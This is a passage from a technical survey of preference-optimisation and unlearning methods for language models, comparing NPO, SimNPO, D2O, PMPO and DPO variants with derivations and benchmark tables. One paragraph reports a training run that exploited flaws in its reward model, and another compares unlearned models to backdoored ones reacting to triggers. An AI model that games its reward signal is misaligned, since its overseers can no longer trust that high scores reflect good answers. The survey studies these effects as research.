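| NPO with anchor on retained data | 63.2 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 59.5 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 | 2.3 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent removed the hazardous knowledge only by reducing the whole model to guessing. NPO's weak effect on WMDP may be due to the length of the training texts, which had up to 512 tokens. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.24 when the log-ratio reaches −20, which over 512 tokens is an average drop of only 4% in each token's probability. The weight on a long document can therefore become small while the model still remembers most of the text. The strength of the training must matter too, since the same loss erased everything on MUSE.

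SimNPO, a variant of NPO, drops the reference model and corrects for length. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its loss for a response of $n$ tokens as

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of zero or more. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, the weight on its log-probability is

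$$\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0$, this weight is $0.90/n$ for a memorised text with a typical token probability of 0.9, and $0.02/n$ for a text where it is 0.1. NPO starts with the same weight on every response, whereas SimNPO concentrates on those the model is still likely to produce. Models trained with SimNPO forgot much more than those trained with NPO in both tests, but lost 9 to 11 points on MMLU.

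CALIBURN applies the same idea to single tokens. It replaces each token's reference probability with one minus the token's current probability, under a stop-gradient. The weight is then close to $\beta$ for tokens that the model confidently predicts and close to zero for those it has already suppressed. With an added anchor on retained data, CALIBURN brought the Harry Potter score to zero and kept MMLU at 59.5. Adding an anchor to NPO made the model forget less. These comparisons come from CALIBURN's developers, who had more reason to tune their own loss well than to tune NPO.

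Qin and colleagues attribute NPO's weakness to the missing chosen response, so their method constructs a substitute. At each position, it lowers the logits of the model's most likely tokens to make a preferred distribution and raises them to make a dispreferred one. Training on these two distributions, with a matching loss on retained data, gave a forget quality of 0.86 and a utility of 0.57 on the 10% TOFU task.

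Low scores on a forget set don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Dang and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back after further fine-tuning, even on unrelated tasks. They also argue that unlearning makes models fragile, so that a single word from the forget set can disrupt the answer to an otherwise harmless question. They think the model has learned to associate such words with disturbed internal states, much as a backdoored model learns to react to a trigger.

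### Contrasting bad answers with the model's own samples

In alignment, the rejected responses are usually harmful answers, and the model should stop giving them without becoming less useful. Duan and colleagues developed distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) for this purpose. It fills the place of the chosen response with $K$ answers that the model itself generated:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}h_i-\alpha h_r\right)$$

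Here $h_i$ is the log-ratio of the $i$-th sample and $h_r$ is that of an answer that humans labelled harmful. The gradient has a single weight for the whole group:

$$-\sigma\!\left(\alpha h_r-\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_i h_i\right)\left[\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_i g_i-\alpha g_r\right]$$

where $g_i$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the total push on the samples and $\alpha$ the push on the harmful answer. Duan and colleagues set both to 0.1 and used 11 samples per prompt, so each sample gets one eleventh of the upward push. One bad sample in the group does limited harm.

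These samples work as an anchor, by an identity from the discussion of falling likelihoods. If the samples come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is an estimate of $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$. Raising it means staying close to the reference model. If they come from some other distribution $q$, the average estimates

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$$

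The first term is fixed, so training pulls the policy towards $q$. In D2O, $q$ is a safer distribution than the reference model. Duan and colleagues generated the samples by adding instructions to each prompt, such as a request to avoid all harmful content, and removed these instructions for training. They produced most of the samples before training. Generating new samples during training made almost no difference.

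In the experiments, Alpaca-7B was trained further on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Separate models trained on the same dataset scored the answers for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared each model's answers with the original Alpaca's.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
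| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Harmful answers only (the NPO loss) | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO with the model's samples as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O, samples made without safety instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Training on the harmful answers alone gave nearly the same scores as DPO on the full pairs, so the human-chosen answers added very little here. This supports the complaint that chosen responses are unreliable. D2O reduced harmfulness much further, but helpfulness fell by 1.31 from the original model's. DPO trained on the same samples and harmful answers as D2O achieved about three quarters of D2O's reduction in harmfulness and left helpfulness unchanged. D2O's advantage over this version of DPO is therefore partly a different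 trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The last row of the table shows that D2O's results depend heavily on what the anchor preserves. Without the safety instructions, the samples resembled the original model's answers, and D2O left the model almost as harmful as before, which was worse than using no samples at all. The safety instructions thus served much of the purpose that chosen responses serve in DPO, but they weren't sufficient alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the samples generated with these instructions lowered harmfulness only to −1.44 and reduced the MMLU score from 38.6 to 27.0, while D2O left the score unchanged.

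Changing the two coefficients had no simple effect on the scores. When the harmful answer's coefficient was twice that of the samples ($\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.05$), harmfulness fell to −6.22 and helpfulness to −13.44. But $\alpha=\beta=0.15$ gave almost the same scores as $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.15$, about −2.3 for harmfulness and −14.6 for helpfulness, although the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ was three times as large.

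On Qwen2-1.5B, D2O lowered harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while helpfulness fell only from −1.18 to −1.47. Harmfulness barely changed on Phi-3-mini, which had already gone through safety training. Harmful answers had taught the model what to avoid, but it needed good examples to become more helpful. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select better samples, helpfulness rose from −2.16 to +0.78, while harmfulness again hardly moved, from −15.13 to −15.35.

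### Why suppression needs an anchor

In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive the anchor instead of adding it as a safeguard. PMPO, their method from Google DeepMind, starts with samples from the reference model that a judge has labelled good or bad.

Let $b(y)$ be the probability that the judge labels response $y$ bad, and let $\rho$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. The distribution of its good responses is

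$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(1-b(y))}{1-\rho}$$

A natural objective is to imitate these good responses, which means maximising the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over $q$. Writing out the factor $1-b(y)$ splits this average in two:

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}\left[\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The first sum is the average log-probability of all the reference model's responses, which equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The second is $\rho$ times the average log-probability of the bad ones. Multiplying everything by $(1-\rho)/\rho$ gives an objective to maximise that needs only bad examples and the reference model:

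$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]-\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$$

Imitating the good responses is the same as imitating all responses and subtracting the bad ones. The anchor is the term for imitating all responses. Gradient ascent on the bad responses keeps the subtraction but drops the anchor.

A model trained only on rejected responses can at best learn the reference distribution with the bad responses removed and the probabilities of the others scaled up in equal proportion. It learns no new ranking of the remaining responses, and it learns no responses that the reference model could not already produce.

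The four tokens from the squeezing example show the difference. They start at probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the judge rejects only B, so $\rho=0.2$ and the anchor's weight is 5. The middle column shows the result of taking the unanchored step of size 1 three times.

| Token | Before | Three steps without an anchor | Optimum with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.986 | 0.875 |
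| B (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

B disappears in both columns. With the anchor, A, C and D each become 25% more likely. Without it, C and D lose almost nine tenths of their probability, although nobody rejected them.

The softmax derivative shows how strong the anchor has to be. Write $\kappa$ for its weight, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues call $\beta$. The push on the logit of a response $k$ that the judge never rejects is

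$$\kappa\,\pi_{\text{ref},k}-(\kappa-1)\,\pi_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is its current probability. Without an anchor, $\kappa=0$ and the push is just $\pi_k$, so the most likely response rises fastest and rises faster still as it gains. For any $\kappa$ below 1, part of this feedback remains. Above 1 its sign reverses, and each gain in probability weakens the push. At $\kappa=1/\rho$ the push stops exactly when the response has reached its share of the distribution without the bad responses. A higher $\kappa$ stops the process early and leaves some probability on the bad ones.

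The direction of the divergence also matters. The RLHF objective behind DPO penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can stay small even when the policy drops an uncommon response completely. Removing token C from the original four and rescaling the others gives a divergence of only 0.083. PMPO uses the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$, which is infinite in this case because the reference model still produces C. PMPO's penalty therefore helps preserve uncommon responses that DPO's penalty would allow the policy to drop.

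### Accept-only, reject-only and combined training

Abdolmaleki and colleagues combine the two kinds of feedback in one objective to maximise:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on accepted responses. Training on accepted responses alone used $\alpha = 1$ and usually $\kappa = 0$, training on rejected responses alone used $\alpha = 0$ and usually $\kappa = 2$, and training on both used $\alpha = 0.5$ and usually $\kappa = 0.5$. In most experiments the judge rejected the worse two of every four samples, so $\rho$ was one half, for which the derivation gives $\kappa = 2$ in reject-only training.

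PMPO was first tested on finding the optimum of standard mathematical functions, where every version succeeded. It was then tested on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. For each state, the current policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function separated the better two from the worse two. All three versions learned the tasks, including the one trained only on rejected actions. Reject-only training was very sensitive to the anchor weight $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ was varied from 0 to 2, reject-only training collapsed quickly at 0 and learned well only above 1, the point where the feedback in the softmax changes sign. Accept-only training worked about equally well at every value.

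A policy can learn to run from rejections alone, even though these can only remove behaviour from the reference distribution, because the process is repeated. Abdolmaleki and colleagues regularly replaced the reference policy with the improved one and drew new samples from it. Removing the worse half doubles the probability of whatever remains, so an action that survives ten rounds can become about a thousand times as likely. The judge also compares the new samples with one another each round, so an action that counted as good early on may be rejected later. Reject-only training with fresh samples therefore gets much more information than a fixed list of bad answers contains.

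The language-model experiment used the same procedure. Gemma 2B answered about 500,000 user prompts, four times each, and a reward model ranked the answers. The reward rose with training on accepted answers alone, rejected answers alone, or both. Training on both raised it fastest and gave results competitive with DPO. Reject-only training again needed a sufficiently strong anchor. The combined version was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its reward stayed high, but in the middle of training GPT-4 began to choose its answers less often. The reward curves don't show which version would have given the best answers if each had stopped at the right time.

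Rejected examples helped most with a fixed dataset of 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm picking up and stacking objects. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on all the episodes, then used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. They couldn't compute the divergence directly, so they used behaviour cloning (supervised imitation) on all 140,000 episodes as the anchor.

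| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Accepted actions and cloning | 26 |
| Rejected actions and cloning | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and cloning | 93 |

Accepted actions added almost nothing to cloning, because the labelled episodes contained few of them, while rejected actions more than tripled the reward. The robot learned to stack from the recorded episodes, not from the rejected actions themselves. Those episodes already contained the skill, mixed with many failures, and the rejections cancelled the imitation of the failures. The gap between 77 and 93 shows that good examples still helped once the bad behaviour was gone. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and that the effect may be smaller in more natural settings.

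## Experiments that vary or remove one side

PMPO compared training on accepted, rejected and combined feedback, so some runs left out one side entirely, but it used its own loss instead of DPO's. Experiments with DPO itself have tested the effects of weight, which is the coefficient the loss puts on each half of the gradient, and of data quality, which is how good the chosen and rejected responses are when both coefficients stay at 1. Papers often fail to separate the two. A model that does equally well with better or worse rejected responses may still need the rejected half, because those responses affect the policy in both cases.

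### Which half moves the model towards its final answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what each half of the DPO gradient contributes over a whole run. Tracking probabilities cannot show this, because both halves change them at once. Their method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the trained model:

1. Train with ordinary DPO and save checkpoints along the way.
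2. Let the final model answer a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient $g_e$ of the endpoints' log-probability, along with the two halves of the DPO gradient.
4. Take the inner product of $g_e$ with the update that each half would make.

For a single pair, the two scores are

$$s_c=\beta\sigma(-m)\,g_e\cdot g_c,\qquad s_r=-\beta\sigma(-m)\,g_e\cdot g_r$$

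A positive score means a small step on that half alone would make the final model's answers more likely. The scores of the two halves add up to the score of the whole update. Wang and colleagues took single real steps from several checkpoints, and the scores predicted the resulting changes almost perfectly.

In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen half moved Pythia towards its final answers, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which were not used in training, the chosen half at first moved both models towards their final answers and the rejected half moved them away, but these effects later reversed. In the Qwen run, the reversal happened between steps 120 and 150.

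A negative score for the chosen half means that making the chosen responses more likely would make the final model's answers less likely. So late in training, the model was moving towards answers that its chosen responses did not support. The squeezing effect could cause this, because it shifts probability to responses outside the training pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret it more favourably, as a possible reason why DPO generalises to new prompts better than supervised fine-tuning. The probe cannot show which interpretation is right, because its endpoints are whatever answers the final model produced, good or bad.

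The exchange happened again, at about the same steps, in an online DPO run that sampled fresh pairs from Qwen3-1.7B before every update, so off-policy data did not cause it.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a half that moves the model away from its endpoints does harm. They first trained without the rejected half from the start, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In a second experiment, they took DPO checkpoints from step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen and continued training without the chosen half. GPT-5.5 compared the models' answers to AlpacaEval prompts with those of the model before DPO. Both removals lowered the win rate, so they conclude that each half usefully restrains the other. However, the removals also weakened the whole update, because the remaining half's coefficient stayed at 1.

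### Moving weight from the chosen to the rejected side

Their controlled DPO puts more weight on whichever half is moving the model towards its endpoints. It multiplies the chosen half by $2(1-\lambda_t)$ and the rejected half by $2\lambda_t$, where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 between two chosen steps. The coefficients are outside the logistic function and always add up to 2, as they do in DPO. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues selected a transition from step 2,500 to step 6,500:

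| Step | Chosen coefficient | Rejected coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | 2 | 0 |
| 3,500 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,500 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| From 6,500 | 0 | 2 |

The schedule is nearly the opposite of Chen, Wu and colleagues' advice to keep the ratio of the two coefficients within a narrow range. For the example pair with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen response would rise while the rejected one falls for only about 350 steps.

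Over three seeds, controlled DPO had a higher average win rate than DPO for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B. It also had higher win rates than DPO with alternative schedules on Qwen and Llama. On Qwen, these schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9% of comparisons, compared with 72.1% for DPO. On Llama, they won between 69.5% and 77.5%, compared with 67.1% for DPO.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the removal experiments, because Controlled DPO makes almost the same two removals within one run. It trains Pythia without the rejected half for 2,500 steps and without the chosen half after step 6,500. A low win rate partway through training therefore does not mean the finished model will be worse. The doubled coefficients may also matter, since the removal experiments did not compensate for the missing half.

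Every schedule tested moves weight from chosen to rejected responses, so the experiments don't show whether the direction of the shift matters. A run that shifts weight from rejected to chosen would test the explanation based on endpoints. The baselines may also have been easy to beat. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times the peak rate in their online run with the same model. Ordinary DPO may displace a lot of probability at that rate, which would leave more room for improvement by any schedule that starts with little weight on the rejected response.

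In PPO, the halves kept the same roles. PPO trains on responses from the current model and gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. Updates on tokens with positive advantages always moved the model towards its final answers, and updates on tokens with negative advantages always moved it away. The same held for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses per prompt and computes each one's advantage from its reward relative to the group's average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates keep the model exploring alternatives. However, PPO's total score was slightly below zero at the checkpoints they tested, even though training did lead to those final answers. The probe leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the optimiser's rescaling of gradients, so it may miss part of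 what moved the model.

They also varied the weight of the negative side in PPO and GRPO, and again reported better scores in every setting. For Gemma4-E4B on a function-calling task, the selected schedule never reduced the negative weight by more than 0.1%, and for Qwen3-1.7B with PPO, never by more than 1%. Changes this small can hardly improve a model by rebalancing the two sides, so chance or the selection of schedules is a likelier explanation for the better scores in those two settings. For Llama3-8B, the best schedule cut the negative weight by up to 95% at some steps, while for Qwen3.5-9B, the best schedule raised it.

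### Equal weights, better or worse data

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the responses while keeping the loss fixed. The experiments start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model sorted five responses into tiers from best to worst. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three seeds. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

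| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Best | None (supervised fine-tuning) | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| Best | Fresh samples from the model | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 |

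Varying the quality of the chosen responses changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while varying the quality of the rejected responses changed it by 2.9. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses dominates. Supervised fine-tuning on only the best responses came within a point of DPO.

The results on the other two benchmarks, IFEval and TruthfulQA, favor the chosen side less strongly. DPO with the worst responses as rejected beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.3 points on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, replacing high-tier rejected responses with the worst ones added 3.5 points, while replacing high-tier chosen responses with the best ones added only 0.9. The claim that rejected quality matters little therefore holds best for conversation benchmarks scored by a judge.

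Raising the quality tier of the chosen responses also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones, so the wider gap could explain the effect of better chosen responses. Two further comparisons separate the effect of the gap from that of chosen quality. With the gap held nearly constant, chosen responses that scored 2.2 points higher under the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap by 1.6 reward points raised the score by only 1.4 points. Per reward point, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was about 4.0 points for better chosen responses and 0.9 for a wider gap.

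The last row of the table has a mathematical explanation. The policy's probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the policy's own samples, is zero:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

If the rejected responses are random samples from the current policy and each pair has nearly the same shared weight, their gradients cancel on average. At small $\beta$ the shared weight is close to $\beta/2$ for every pair, so training is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. But if a judge or an automatic checker keeps only the bad samples, their average gradient is generally not zero, and the model learns something from suppressing them.

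### The case for the rejected side in multimodal models

In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study models that answer questions about images. They argue that DPO outperforms further supervised fine-tuning because of the information in rejected responses. Their theoretical support is Feng and colleagues' ratio of derivatives, which does not show how far each probability moves, so their experiments are more informative.

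The nSFT experiments trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 images from each of three datasets. The plainest version of DPO used the dataset's own annotation as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning used the annotations alone. The paper's own method, nSFT, also uses the rejected answers but never lowers their probability. It finds mistakes in them, using GPT-4 or a direct comparison with the annotation, and turns these mistakes into new questions with correct answers. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, for example, it trains on "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No". The table shows the total score change over nine benchmarks, calculated from the paper's totals for three groups of tests.

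| Images from | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | nSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRVQA (book covers) | +1.1 | +2.3 | +14.4 |
| TextCaps (short captions) | +1.0 | +7.9 | +16.2 |
| LLaVA-150k (long captions) | +3.7 | +4.8 | +18.7 |

With the same chosen responses, adding the rejected half helped on all three datasets, though only slightly on two. On the hallucination tests with LLaVA-150k, supervised fine-tuning did better than DPO, by 5.1 to 1.3. nSFT, which has no negative gradient, produced much larger gains. The model's mistakes were useful because they showed what to teach it, and training on corrected examples worked better than suppressing the mistakes. This is evidence for collecting rejected responses, but it gives no reason to put a larger coefficient on them. It also doesn't isolate the value of the rejected responses themselves, since GPT-4 and the annotations supplied the corrections.

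### Whether a model should learn from its own mistakes

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* holds the chosen responses fixed and shows that the source of the rejected ones can determine whether DPO helps. Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B first went through supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 new problems. For each new problem, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. Only the source of the failed programs varied. In a control, supervised fine-tuning continued on the same chosen solutions instead.

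The model attempted each of 5,000 held-out problems four times. The table shows its average success rate, then the share of problems it solved at least once.

| Model | Chosen solutions only | DPO, own failures | DPO, best smaller source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 / 70.0 | 52.7 / 69.9 | 58.5 / 70.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 / 72.7 | 58.2 / 73.7 | 62.6 / 74.0 |
| 32B | 64.5 / 74.5 | 63.1 / 76.0 | 65.5 / 76.1 |
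| 72B | 65.0 / 75.9 | 65.1 / 76.4 | 67.5 / 77.2 |

At the three smaller sizes, training against the model's own failures gave a lower average success rate than using no rejected responses. Using failures from a smaller Qwen model raised the average success rate at every size. All 18 combinations of model and smaller source gave better results than either version of the model's own failures, from before or after it imitated GPT-4o, so a chance result in one run cannot explain the pattern. The advantage was less consistent on other programming benchmarks, where the 32B model scored below the control when trained against failures from the 0.5B model.

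Some of the benefit had little to do with specific errors. For the 14B model, real failed programs matched to the correct problems gave 62.6%, and the same programs assigned to the wrong problems gave 62.0%. Also shuffling the words and symbols of the mismatched programs, which turned them into nonsense, still gave 61.7%. Random text of the same length gave 60.9%, no better than the control. Suppressing code-like text therefore gave nearly half of the gain. This is strange if DPO works by penalizing specific mistakes. The paper's explanation is that the shuffled programs keep features typical of code, but it doesn't cover why lowering the probability of those features should help.

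The paper attributes the difference between sources mainly to how probable the rejected responses are under the reference model. When the 1.5B model wrote eight candidates per problem, training against less probable ones gave 63.1%, and training against more probable ones gave 61.9%. This result may be compatible with the squeezing effect, which is worst for improbable responses, because the responses here were improbable only relative to the others. Under the 14B reference model, the typical token probability was about 0.92 in the model's own failures and 0.75 in those from the 3B model. Both are far above the typical probabilities at which Gate-DPO weakens the rejected half. Training against moderately unlikely failures may therefore be useful even if suppressing very unlikely ones does harm.

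Other studies support training on plausible mistakes. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that near misses had more influence than other wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning. The difference in task could explain the conflict with Hamdan and Yuret. On a multiple-choice test, the model ranks given answers, and near misses are the hardest to rank. In programming, the model has to write the answer, and a near miss shares most of its code with a correct solution, so suppressing it is more likely to lower the probability of the chosen solution as well.

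These findings are compatible with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. The choice of rejected responses changed the 14B model's success rate by up to 4.5 points, not far from the 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The programming study held the chosen solutions fixed, so it could not show whether their quality has a larger effect. The two papers also vary different properties. A reward model's score measures how bad a response is but is a poor guide to how likely the trained model is to produce it.

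### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

When software can check an answer, a model can train on its own correct and incorrect attempts without pairing them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight new attempts per problem. They compared updating the model on correct attempts only, on incorrect ones only, and on both. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

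| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, 0.1 weight on correct | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on incorrect attempts alone produced almost all of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy on MATH, and the model could still solve as many problems within 256 attempts as before. Training on correct attempts alone also improved single-attempt accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved within 256 attempts. The AIME results are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so each one changes the pass@256 score by 3.3 points.

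Suppressing a wrong token raises the probabilities of the others in proportion to their current values, as in the squeezing effect. This works here because a model that eventually solves 96.9% of the problems often has a correct continuation among its likely alternatives, so the displaced probability tends to make a correct answer more likely. If the likely alternatives were also wrong, the same update would reinforce them.

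Sampling fresh attempts from the model also limits the suppression. In a fixed dataset, a rejected token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98 on its logit every time training reaches it, before any weighting. When the model samples its own attempts, that token appears only 2% of the time, so the average push is about 0.02. The total push also shrinks as wrong answers become rarer. This probably explains how Zhu, Xia and colleagues could train on incorrect attempts without the explicit anchor that reject-only PMPO needed. But performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on incorrect attempts, and a small weight on correct attempts prevented the decline.

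The weight of 0.1 on correct attempts favours the incorrect side less than it appears to, because the balance also depends on how many attempts are correct. At 63% accuracy, the incorrect attempts have nearly six times the total weight of the correct ones. At 91% the totals are equal, and above that the correct attempts have more. GRPO instead makes the totals equal within each group, so if seven of eight attempts are correct, the incorrect one gets seven times the weight of each correct one. A coefficient from reinforcement learning therefore cannot be carried over directly to DPO, where every pair has one response on each side.

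### Older samples favour the correct side

The advice changes when the responses come from an older version of the model or another source. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's reward minus a baseline $V$. Suppose half the responses are correct, with a reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a reward of 0. A baseline of 0.5 gives correct responses a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones a weight of −0.5. Lowering the baseline to 0.3 changes these weights to +0.7 and −0.3.

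Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy improves if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. They conclude that on-policy training can safely use both high and low rewards, while off-policy training benefits from emphasising high ones. Their experiments on simple choice problems and on language models support this conclusion.

Lowering the baseline also acts as an anchor. In the example, it adds 0.2 to the weight of every response, correct or not, which is equivalent to adding a term that trains the model to imitate all the sampled data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both derive this equivalence. PMPO's anchor also trains the model to imitate every response from the reference model. Lowering the baseline can therefore be interpreted equally as trusting correct answers more or as staying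 near the distribution that produced the data.

An outside test gave mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the lower baseline with GRPO on older samples. The lower baseline averaged 48.4 over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored higher on MATH500 (79.2 compared with 70.2) but lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems, including AIME 2025 (14.2 compared with 18.5).

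*ASymPO* (2026) instead argues that good and bad responses should contribute about the same total loss, in opposite directions, when sampling lags behind the updates and the probabilities under the older model are unavailable. As with DPO, equal loss does not guarantee equal gradients or equal changes in probability, so this is a different kind of balance from the one that Arnal and colleagues reject.

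Standard DPO uses fixed data, so Arnal and colleagues' result suggests giving more weight to the chosen side, as DPO-Shift does. Controlled DPO also trains on fixed data but ends with all its weight on the rejected side. This may work because the first phase has already raised the probability of the chosen responses, and because the shared weight still shrinks for pairs that the model separates widely. Nobody has tested either explanation.

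### Win rates, repeated attempts and model size

Some of these disagreements depend on the measure. In the programming study, the 14B model trained against its own failures had a lower average success rate across random samples than the control, 58.2% against 60.9%. But it solved more problems at least once in four attempts, and it did better when it always chose its most likely token, 63.3% against 62.5%. The measure also matters in Zhu, Xia and colleagues' results, where training on correct attempts scores well with one attempt per problem but poorly with 256.

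A judged win rate normally uses one answer per prompt, so it cannot detect this loss of variety. Judges also reward tone, format and completeness, which good chosen responses demonstrate. A maths checker rewards only the final answer, which a capable model may already be able to reach. This difference could explain why supervised fine-tuning on the best responses nearly matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and why suppressing errors nearly matched full reinforcement learning on MATH.

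Wang and colleagues report raw win rates for controlled DPO, and correcting for length can change a comparison, as it did for AdaDPO. The gains of 11 to 16 points on Qwen are too large to be sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but longer answers could account for part of them.

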